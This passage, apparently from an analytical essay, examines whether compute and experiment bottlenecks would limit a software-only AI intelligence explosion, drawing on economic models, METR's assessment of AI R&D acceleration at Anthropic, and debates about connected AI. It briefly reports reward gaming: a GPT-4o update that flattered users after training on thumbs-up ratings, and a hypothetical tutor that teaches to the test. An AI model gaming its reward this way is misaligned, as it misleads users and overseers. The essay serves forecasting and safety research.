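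Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can predict unusually well from rats whether an osteoporosis drug will work in people, and 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare even among high-risk patients, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Companies therefore have little incentive to develop even good osteoporosis drugs.

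But people cause part of this wait. Bone density can be a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome doctors care about and changes sooner. Researchers spent 12 years getting it qualified for use in trials, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than a lack of science. She also reports, from informal interviews with industry leaders, that early trials in Australia start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, because most Australian trials need approval only from an ethics committee.

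Laboratory work shows the same mixture of physical and institutional delay. Blekhman discusses Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two AI systems described in *Nature* papers in 2026. In hours, they read literature, formed hypotheses and interpreted data, work that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay adds that Robin had proposed testing it on one type of eye cell, but the laboratory used another that was quicker to get. The commenter also notes that if AI suggests candidates faster than laboratories can test them, more will depend on how well it ranks them. Researchers could check the rankings by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones.

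A San Francisco company called Capable has announced a laboratory that can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that AI design is only one of its six components. The others include rapid synthesis and testing on cells and mice, and the company saves time by keeping its own animals, getting protocols approved in advance and having vets on standby. He concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. That is fair, but it also means that much of the usual delay was queueing and paperwork rather than biology. Blekhman's own list of bottlenecks includes the 12 to 18 months that a grant takes to arrive.

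Simulation has replaced measurement most successfully in protein folding, the first problem that the AI was supposed to solve in the scenario Kelly mocked. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often in minutes, whereas measuring one in a laboratory can take years. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, calls this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure matches AlphaFold's roughly 200 million predicted structures if each would have taken a student five years. However, AlphaFold replaced new measurements only after learning from more than 100,000 structures that people had measured over half a century. Knowing a protein's shape is also far from enough to tell whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

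### Fields that check answers by computing

Waiting is not equally important in every field:

| Question | What settles it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | A proof checker | Usually minutes or hours |
| Does this program pass its tests? | Running it | Seconds to hours |
| Does this compound kill these cells? | A cell culture | Days or weeks |
| Does this drug prevent fractures? | A clinical trial | Three to five years |
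| Does this treatment extend human life? | Following people as they age | Decades |
| Does this new particle exist? | A sufficiently powerful collider | A decade or more if nobody has built it |

In November 2025, Duraisamy wrote in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) that mathematics would not be "solved in 2026" but that AI might completely transform it within a couple of years, because mathematical ideas can be checked so quickly. For drugs and materials, he expected AI to produce candidates in hours and testing to take years. A year later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had produced their machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while the drug rentosertib had taken three years to complete its first trials. Differences in difficulty alone cannot explain this contrast, since the hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years.

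This supports Kelly's claim about medicine, but it also shows how far machines can get in fields where thinking and checking are enough. The question for an intelligence explosion is where AI design belongs in the table. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a new algorithm can be tested on a computer, although the test may need a lot of computing power.

### What would refute the speed limit

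Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest version of the objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. They do not expect AI to stop improving. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

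Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to affect the economy gradually, but it may not hold back an AI company improving its own systems. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra told Narayanan she worried that companies might use AI almost exclusively for further AI research, so the outside world would notice little until very capable systems suddenly arrived. Narayanan answered that the effects outside would still be gradual. But part of his case for a speed limit on AI development also applies inside such companies. He argued that AI agents have to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in real organisations, where learning takes time and mistakes have serious consequences.

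He also said that truly convincing simulations would count against his view, as would skills that carry over from games to more open-ended tasks. He said he would substantially change his views if internal records showed that AI companies were rapidly letting AI systems lead teams and handle large sums of money. Language models that can operate an unfamiliar humanoid robot after five practice episodes are some evidence of the carry-over he described, but the evidence is limited because the robot was simulated and its mistakes had no consequences.

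A machine that found a cure for a major disease just by reading the existing literature, with trials needed only to confirm it, would refute most of what Kelly wrote, though he did not propose a test himself. Jones's account would be hard to defend if growth accelerated sharply while people still did many essential tasks that machines could not.

In the interview with Patel, Amodei repeated his hunch that the AI he described would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. If it does, and biology has made only 20 years' worth of progress by the late 2030s, his forecast will have been wrong. His prediction about the human lifespan will take longer to check. As he admits in a footnote, people might double it within those years without knowing yet, because nobody who received the treatment would have had time to reach 150.

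## Computing power for experiments as a limit on AI research

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow medicine because its experiments are computations. A researcher can test a new training method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing them. This requires no patients, lab mice or particle colliders, and a machine with no connection to the outside world could do it if it had enough chips and electricity. The objection to an intelligence explosion then becomes that the machine has too few computers, rather than that it has no world to learn from.

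Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the final training of released models took only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to training runs that did not directly produce a released model.

Suppose a developer can't buy more chips but has AI systems that can do its researchers' work. It might soon have a thousand times as much thought going into experiments, with no more computing power to run them. If good thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, the result could be a software-only intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms while hardware stays fixed. Otherwise, the AI systems will spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

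### The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this question into an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(C, L)^λ

The symbols mean:

- A is the quality of the algorithms. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work.
- C is research compute, the computing power that the developer spends on experiments.
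- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it.
- F combines C and L into a single quantity, research effort.
- φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is one half, four times the effort gives only twice the progress.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

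Research effort depends on σ, in this case the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute:

F(C, L) = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, this formula is undefined, and its limit, C^γ · L^(1−γ), replaces it. When σ is one half, the formula is the same as the one for the project made of thinking and waiting, with experiments in place of waiting.

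Suppose that γ is one half and research compute never changes. Adding labour then multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | About 25,000 | No limit |

With the same chips, having 1,000 times as many researchers only about doubles research output if σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by 266 if σ is 2.

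The limit also depends on γ, the weight given to compute. When σ is one half, the limit is 1/γ, so reducing γ from one half to a tenth would raise the limit from 2 to 10. A low γ would mean that researchers' time is currently the scarcer input, which is possible because AI companies have increased their computing power faster than their staff.

To get an explosion, research labour has to grow as the algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu assume that an AI arrives that can replace human researchers completely, and write:

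L = H + A · M/m

H is the human workforce, M is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, and m is the computing power one AI researcher needs when A is 1. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Everything except A stays fixed.

Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. Growth is explosive if this rate keeps rising as A rises:

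| Case | What happens to research effort as A grows | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | It approaches a limit | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | It grows like A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | It grows like A | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, let φ be 0.4, λ be 0.8 and γ be 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and progress explodes. If σ is 1, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows but never stops. If σ is below 1, an explosion would be possible only if φ rose from 0.4 to above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

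The condition for σ below 1 is stricter than Chalmers's argument requires, since machines could reach AI++ without growth that accelerates forever. If σ is 0.83, a thousand times the labour would multiply research effort by ten, and a few years of that might be enough to reach AI++. But if σ is one half and the weights are equal, AI researchers on fixed hardware could at most double today's effort, which is too little to count as an explosion.

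### Two estimates that conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to computing, a company that can easily replace them with computing will buy much more of it per employee. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads to a 2% rise in research compute per employee, σ is 2, provided that the company is minimizing the cost of its research.

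They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years in all. They took training compute and chip rental prices from the research organisation Epoch AI and headcounts from a business database. Wage data came partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

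They then tried a second version that replaces computing power with near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments about as large as the biggest training runs. As models get bigger, researchers may need bigger experiments to learn something about the next model. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

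The two versions disagree because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If people spend a larger share of their budget on something as its relative price falls, it is a substitute for the other things they buy. Computing fits this pattern, since its price fell steeply compared with wages while its share of spending grew. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell, so the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to these experiments, as people do when something becomes more expensive and they cannot replace it.

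Both estimates are reported with more decimal places than the data justify. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that research compute was closer to nine times training compute, at least if it counts the same things. That difference alone would not matter, since multiplying all the figures for research compute by 27 leaves the slope unchanged, but a change in the ratio over time would.

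The first estimate of σ, 2.58, would stay above 1 even if the ratio of research to training compute had changed a fair amount. If wages rose tenfold relative to computing prices, that ratio would have to have fallen about 38-fold for the true σ to be 1. The estimate is more sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ came out at 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively unchanged, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for an explosion to be plausible.

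The fixed ratio almost completely undermines the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then by assumption every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance they are supposed to measure. The calculation can only capture how headcount changed with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The data are therefore consistent with almost every value of σ proposed in the dispute.

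### Getting more out of each experiment

Because there is little good data on AI research, sceptics have used estimates from other fields. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He notes that such studies typically cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many thousands. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than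 its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, even unlimited labour could not speed progress up that much.

Davidson also thinks AI researchers have more ways to get by with less computing power than factory managers have to get by with fewer machines. They could choose experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Suppose 90 out of 100 experiments are failures that a good researcher can recognise a tenth of the way through. Stopping them then reduces the total computation from 100 full experiments' worth to 19, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas. More efficient code would help too, though if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double its speed.

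A developer can make these gains only once. They raise the limit without removing it, so if σ is below 1, they postpone the slowdown. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will perform on a full-sized model from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. It would change only if the computing power needed for each experiment kept falling as the algorithms improved.

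Davidson argues that developers could run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, so the developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This is his most important reply because it removes the assumption that the number of experiments is fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both labour and experiments doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ (how easily labour replaces compute). If both inputs grow in proportion to A, the condition for an explosion therefore becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases.

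The sceptic answers that experiments on models of a fixed ability become less informative over time. Retraining a model from 2019 would teach researchers little about one from late 2026, even if it took almost no computing power. On this view, the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, and better algorithms do not allow more of them, because the frontier advances as algorithms improve.

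Davidson replies that the same reasoning implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen. Yet algorithms kept improving as fast as before. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments if σ were that low. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing quickly and may still have been far below the point where adding more stops helping.

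Davidson guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly limit an explosion early on but might end it later. He thinks there is a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year. Eth and Davidson (2025) were more optimistic about the feedback loop in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, but they set σ to 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably a little too high.

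Even a σ of exactly 1 may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where compute has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. If only labour can grow, the returns to research fall about threefold, below the level an explosion requires. A company's spending on chips relative to salaries may therefore matter as much as σ.

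### Improvements that depend on scale

Of Davidson's ways to save computing power, experimenting on small models takes the least, but it works only if results on small models predict results on large ones. Suppose method X needs a third as much computing power as the usual method at every model size, while method Y needs half as much for a small model but only a hundredth as much for a very large one. A researcher who tests both only on small models will choose X and miss a much larger saving on very large models.

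Many of the most important improvements seem to have been ones whose benefit depends on scale. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises their results. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations they studied made training about 6,930 times more efficient at the frontier. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

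This is a problem for a software-only explosion in two ways. Cheap experiments may fail to find the best improvements, and a developer whose training compute cannot grow may be unable to use them even if it finds them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case, in which a model's capability is:

min(A, T) · T

A is again the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect unless computing power also increases, because the hardware can't exploit better algorithms. In that case, even explosive improvement in algorithms would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion.

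Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful interpretation. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it. A developer with a fixed supply would have strong reason to look for other methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach's figures cannot show which interpretation is right, because they come from a period in which the industry never had to manage on fixed hardware. But they do make it unsafe to assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing power stopped growing.

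### The core feedback loop

By late 2026, economists were trying to measure the whole loop instead of only σ. In what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They ask when this is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. That happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

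- **The return to research**, which is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Both had been tripling every year, so they set this to 1.
- **The effect of capability on research effort**, which nobody has measured properly.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability**, which they put at 6.5.

The unit of capability is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. An effect of 6.5 means that improving the algorithms by 1% adds about 0.065 points, and doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, so the threshold is about 15% more research effort per point.

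For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with AI. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is less than 15%, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

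The gap is wider than it looks, because the engineers were describing their own work, not research as a whole. If labour and experiments have equal weights and σ is 1, quadrupling labour only doubles effort, which works out to about 4% per point. But the average includes a period when AI was of little use to researchers, and the gain from each point appears to be increasing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

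The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If algorithms improve by only 1.5 times a year, Gundlach's estimate for small-scale training, the threshold rises to more than 40%. The calculation identifies what researchers would have to measure, but it cannot yet establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

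An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two steps, only one of which AI can improve. If the two steps use equal resources and AI cuts what one of them needs to a hundredth, the whole process becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that step achieves almost nothing. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when a programmer makes existing code run faster. It may help less with new model designs, because researchers have to train a model before they can judge its design.

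A METR study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss provides some direct evidence of this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human contributors kept producing results for longer.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The discussion so far treats capability as one quantity, but the core loop requires only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and call those useful in the rest of the economy broad capabilities. A system could keep getting better at improving code for training models while making little progress at running a business or judging which scientific problems matter.

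Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would extend to other subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. This is what one would expect from reliable verifiers, and it matters for Chalmers's argument. Good's machine had to surpass people in every intellectual activity. An explosion of narrow capabilities would produce systems that are extremely good at mathematics and programming, but not necessarily AI++, unless those systems discovered a way to make models learn other things just as well. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a system optimizing only for a benchmark score might, for instance, find a method of learning from very few examples that worked in every subject.

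Tadepalli instead divides progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of this work that a given amount of computing power can produce. He shows that a software-only explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and each task gets less computing power.

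Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes successfully in half of its attempts. He calculates that each doubling of this horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. In his central estimate, capability progress is 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency progress is only 1.07 times as fast. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both were fast enough in 49% of cases. As he warns, this figure should not be read as a probability, because it depends heavily on which efficiency estimates are used. The part of Gundlach's efficiency gain that does not depend on scale is about 9% a year, and on that figure alone efficiency progress would be almost ten times too slow.

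The computing power in this model runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model leaves out the computing power for their experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His 49% is therefore about whether AI could supply enough research labour for an explosion. An explosion would also require enough chips for the AI researchers to test their ideas.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

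The best evidence from inside an AI company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

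Lorica reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and of 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so the public can't examine it.

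If the twofold figure is right, AI must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in AI comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so for overall progress to double without extra training compute, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weights, σ is 1 and the supply of experiments has not sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or a factor of about four to nine. Because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra estimates that the factor is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

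This fits a severe experiment bottleneck almost as well as a mild one. With equal weights and no extra research compute, twelve times the labour would multiply research effort by 3.5 if σ is 1, by 3.0 if σ is 0.83 and by 2.5 if σ is 0.7. Staff members' impressions and a speed-up that might be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 are too imprecise to distinguish these cases. Yet more labour could raise research effort without limit if σ is 1, but at most fivefold if σ is 0.7. If Anthropic had no more research compute than before, a σ of 0.5 with equal weights does look doubtful, because it would limit the gain to a factor of two.

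That condition may well not hold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but experiments use research compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. When he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

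He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and research compute has not risen above its trend, labour must have risen 5.3-fold. If research compute is twice its trend, labour need only have tripled. In the second case, a good part of the acceleration came from extra chips, which a developer with fixed hardware could not have added.

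Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and observed none that would prevent further acceleration, nor any strongly diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Lorica describes the finding as covering the next year. Anthropic expects to keep adding computing power over that period, so even a correct forecast would show only that there is no bottleneck while the supply of chips is growing. It would be little evidence for or against an explosion on fixed hardware, though it would be a good reason to expect much faster progress from a company that can still buy more chips.

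A direct test would hold research compute fixed and vary the labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and measure their progress, perhaps using AI systems in place of human researchers to save money. More cheaply, companies could ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The companies already have the teams, chips and AI systems to run either test, but the first would take expensive compute away from their other experiments.

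## What follows for AI systems that are connected to the world

An AI company that can keep buying chips is not the kind of closed system that most of these objections describe. Its models learn from the web, run programs and talk to millions of people, and its income helps pay for more hardware. In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, Heylighen predicted that superhuman intelligence would come from a connected system, though he did not have a company in mind.

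### The Global Brain

Heylighen's alternative to a self-improving AI was the Global Brain, a network of all the world's people and their computers, sensors and communication links. The network organises itself, much as a brain does without any one neuron directing the rest. According to a definition reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Global Brain*, "No person, organization or computer is in control of this system". Traffic apps are a small example. Drivers' phones report their speeds, the app redirects some of the drivers, and their new speeds show whether the advice worked.

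He expected more from this network than from an AI on its own, for three reasons. The network has billions of human eyes and hands as well as its sensors, so it gets the high-bandwidth feedback that an isolated program lacks. People express their values whenever they choose what to read, buy or correct, so nobody has to write those values down. And better coordination can combine knowledge that is now scattered across many people.

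Heylighen predicted that stand-alone AI would never catch up with the network. This seems plausible at first, because people soon connect any useful program to the network, which then has that program's abilities as well as everyone else's.

Chalmers counts Heylighen among the symposium's seven wholehearted sceptics. Heylighen doubted that a machine could reach superhuman intelligence on its own, but he expected superhuman intelligence in the near term, while Chalmers allowed that it could take centuries.

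Hanson argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ levels of intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ at best. He also saw little reason to think that culture and economic growth could, within centuries, open a gap like the one between humans and mice. If he is right, most of the improvement in a Global Brain would have to come from its machines, which makes it less of an alternative to AI than it first appears.

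### Whether language models bear him out

Heylighen has changed his mind about what a program without a body can do. In 2012 he thought it could be at best an expert system. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he credits language models with "remarkable intelligence" and finds their answers almost indistinguishable from those of a person with very deep and broad expertise.

He still thinks intelligence needs values. A mind without them would face what he calls the frame problem, because it would have far too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which were relevant. In his view, language models avoid this because they absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. They have no goals of their own because they do not have to keep themselves alive, and they take their goals from users' prompts. But if text can supply values, a lack of values is no longer a reason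 to expect self-improvement to level off in a model trained on text.

There is a good case that language models vindicate the idea of a Global Brain. Their knowledge and values come from the writing of a vast number of people, and more than a billion people now bring problems to AI systems. Claude needed months of guidance from an expert to produce its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schneider (2026) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that increasingly capable AI systems will connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global brain networks, and that many people are already becoming nodes in one.

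*LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (2025) goes further and claims that models like GPT evolve through dialogue with their users. This is mostly wrong, because a conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Unless the developer later trains on the conversation, the system keeps at most a set of notes for that user.

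One objection to Heylighen is that nobody is supposed to control the Global Brain, yet a few companies own the most capable models and can change them or switch them off. Another is that a trained model can work outside the network. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, disconnect it from the internet and still have it write programs or solve equations. If the model's intelligence belonged to the network, most of it should disappear when the model is disconnected.

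Heylighen was right that the intelligence would come from a connected society. His prediction that stand-alone AI would never catch up with it has held up poorly in mathematics, where AI systems have settled, sometimes from a single prompt, problems that mathematicians had worked on together for decades. The prediction has held up better for questions about the present, because a model without a connection to the world cannot know where an epidemic is spreading this week.

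### Learning from interaction

Human writing may also be a limited source of improvement. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own interactions.

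Their main argument is that an AI that imitates human thinking inherits its mistakes. An AI trained to imitate human thinking 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. A system that only imitates people, or that people reward for answers they already like, would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

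The proposed agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would act through software, instruments and laboratory robots, and would learn to predict the results of its actions so that it could plan. Its rewards would come from those results. For example, an expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it can reward only recipes that look good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report that an odd recipe tastes good.

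By late 2026 the greatest successes of this approach had come from interaction inside computers. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The approach can also help improve AI itself. Silver confirmed in an interview, recounted in *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, that a reinforcement learning system had discovered learning algorithms better than any people had designed. But researchers usually compare such algorithms on video games and other simulated tasks, so this result is little evidence about learning from the outside world.

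Some deployed products learn from their users. In 2025 the software company Cursor began retraining its code-completion model several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But the same year OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

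As Heylighen discusses in his 2026 paper, a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines try to maximise it. The flattery is an example of this, and Heylighen's own examples include teaching to the test. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for an AI language tutor, which would encourage the tutor to teach to the test. They propose using users' feedback to adjust the reward when it leads to bad behaviour, but admit that this is not guaranteed to work. Feedback would probably expose a tutor whose pupils passed exams but could not use the language in everyday situations, but it would be less likely to expose flattery, because users enjoy it.

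Feedback from people can at least be fast. Suppose a company shows a new version of its assistant to 5 million users for a day while another 5 million use the old one. If about half of each group is satisfied, chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 0.03 percentage points, so the company could detect an improvement of 0.1 points within a day. But if the assistant gives health advice, the company learns in that day only whether people liked the advice, and has to wait months or years to find out whether they became healthier.

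No deployed system yet fits the full proposal. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton contrasts language models with an infant exploring its toys, and says that the models cannot generate new knowledge from experience. That claim is now too strong, since models have found new mathematics by testing ideas with a proof checker, and have improved with practice at using an unfamiliar robot, though only by keeping notes and code. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at about a billion dollars, reportedly the largest ever for a European start-up. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works.

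### Growth that pays for itself

A connected AI can also improve without learning anything from its users, because they pay for it. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys chips, experiments and data, and these produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic feedback loops to the core loop in which AI improves algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining if:

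core loop + training loop + research loop > 1

In the training loop, revenue pays for training compute and data, while in the research loop it pays for research compute. The loops' effects add up, so progress can accelerate even if each loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

For the part of the training loop that runs through compute, the strength is:

(% rise in revenue per 1% rise in capability) × (% rise in capability per 1% rise in training compute)

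The second factor is 6.5, as in the core loop, so the threshold is again about 15%. This loop would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised revenue by that much and spending on training rose in proportion.

They have not estimated the economic loops, but a rough estimate is possible from their figures. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue triples every year. Claude Opus 4.8 came out at most 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores 16 points higher. At that rate, revenue would have grown at most 5.7-fold between the two releases, or about 11% per point, which gives the loop through revenue a strength of about 0.7. The core loop adds about 0.6 if each point raises research effort by 9%, or 0.3 if it raises it by 4%. The total is between 1.0 and 1.3, even without the research loop.

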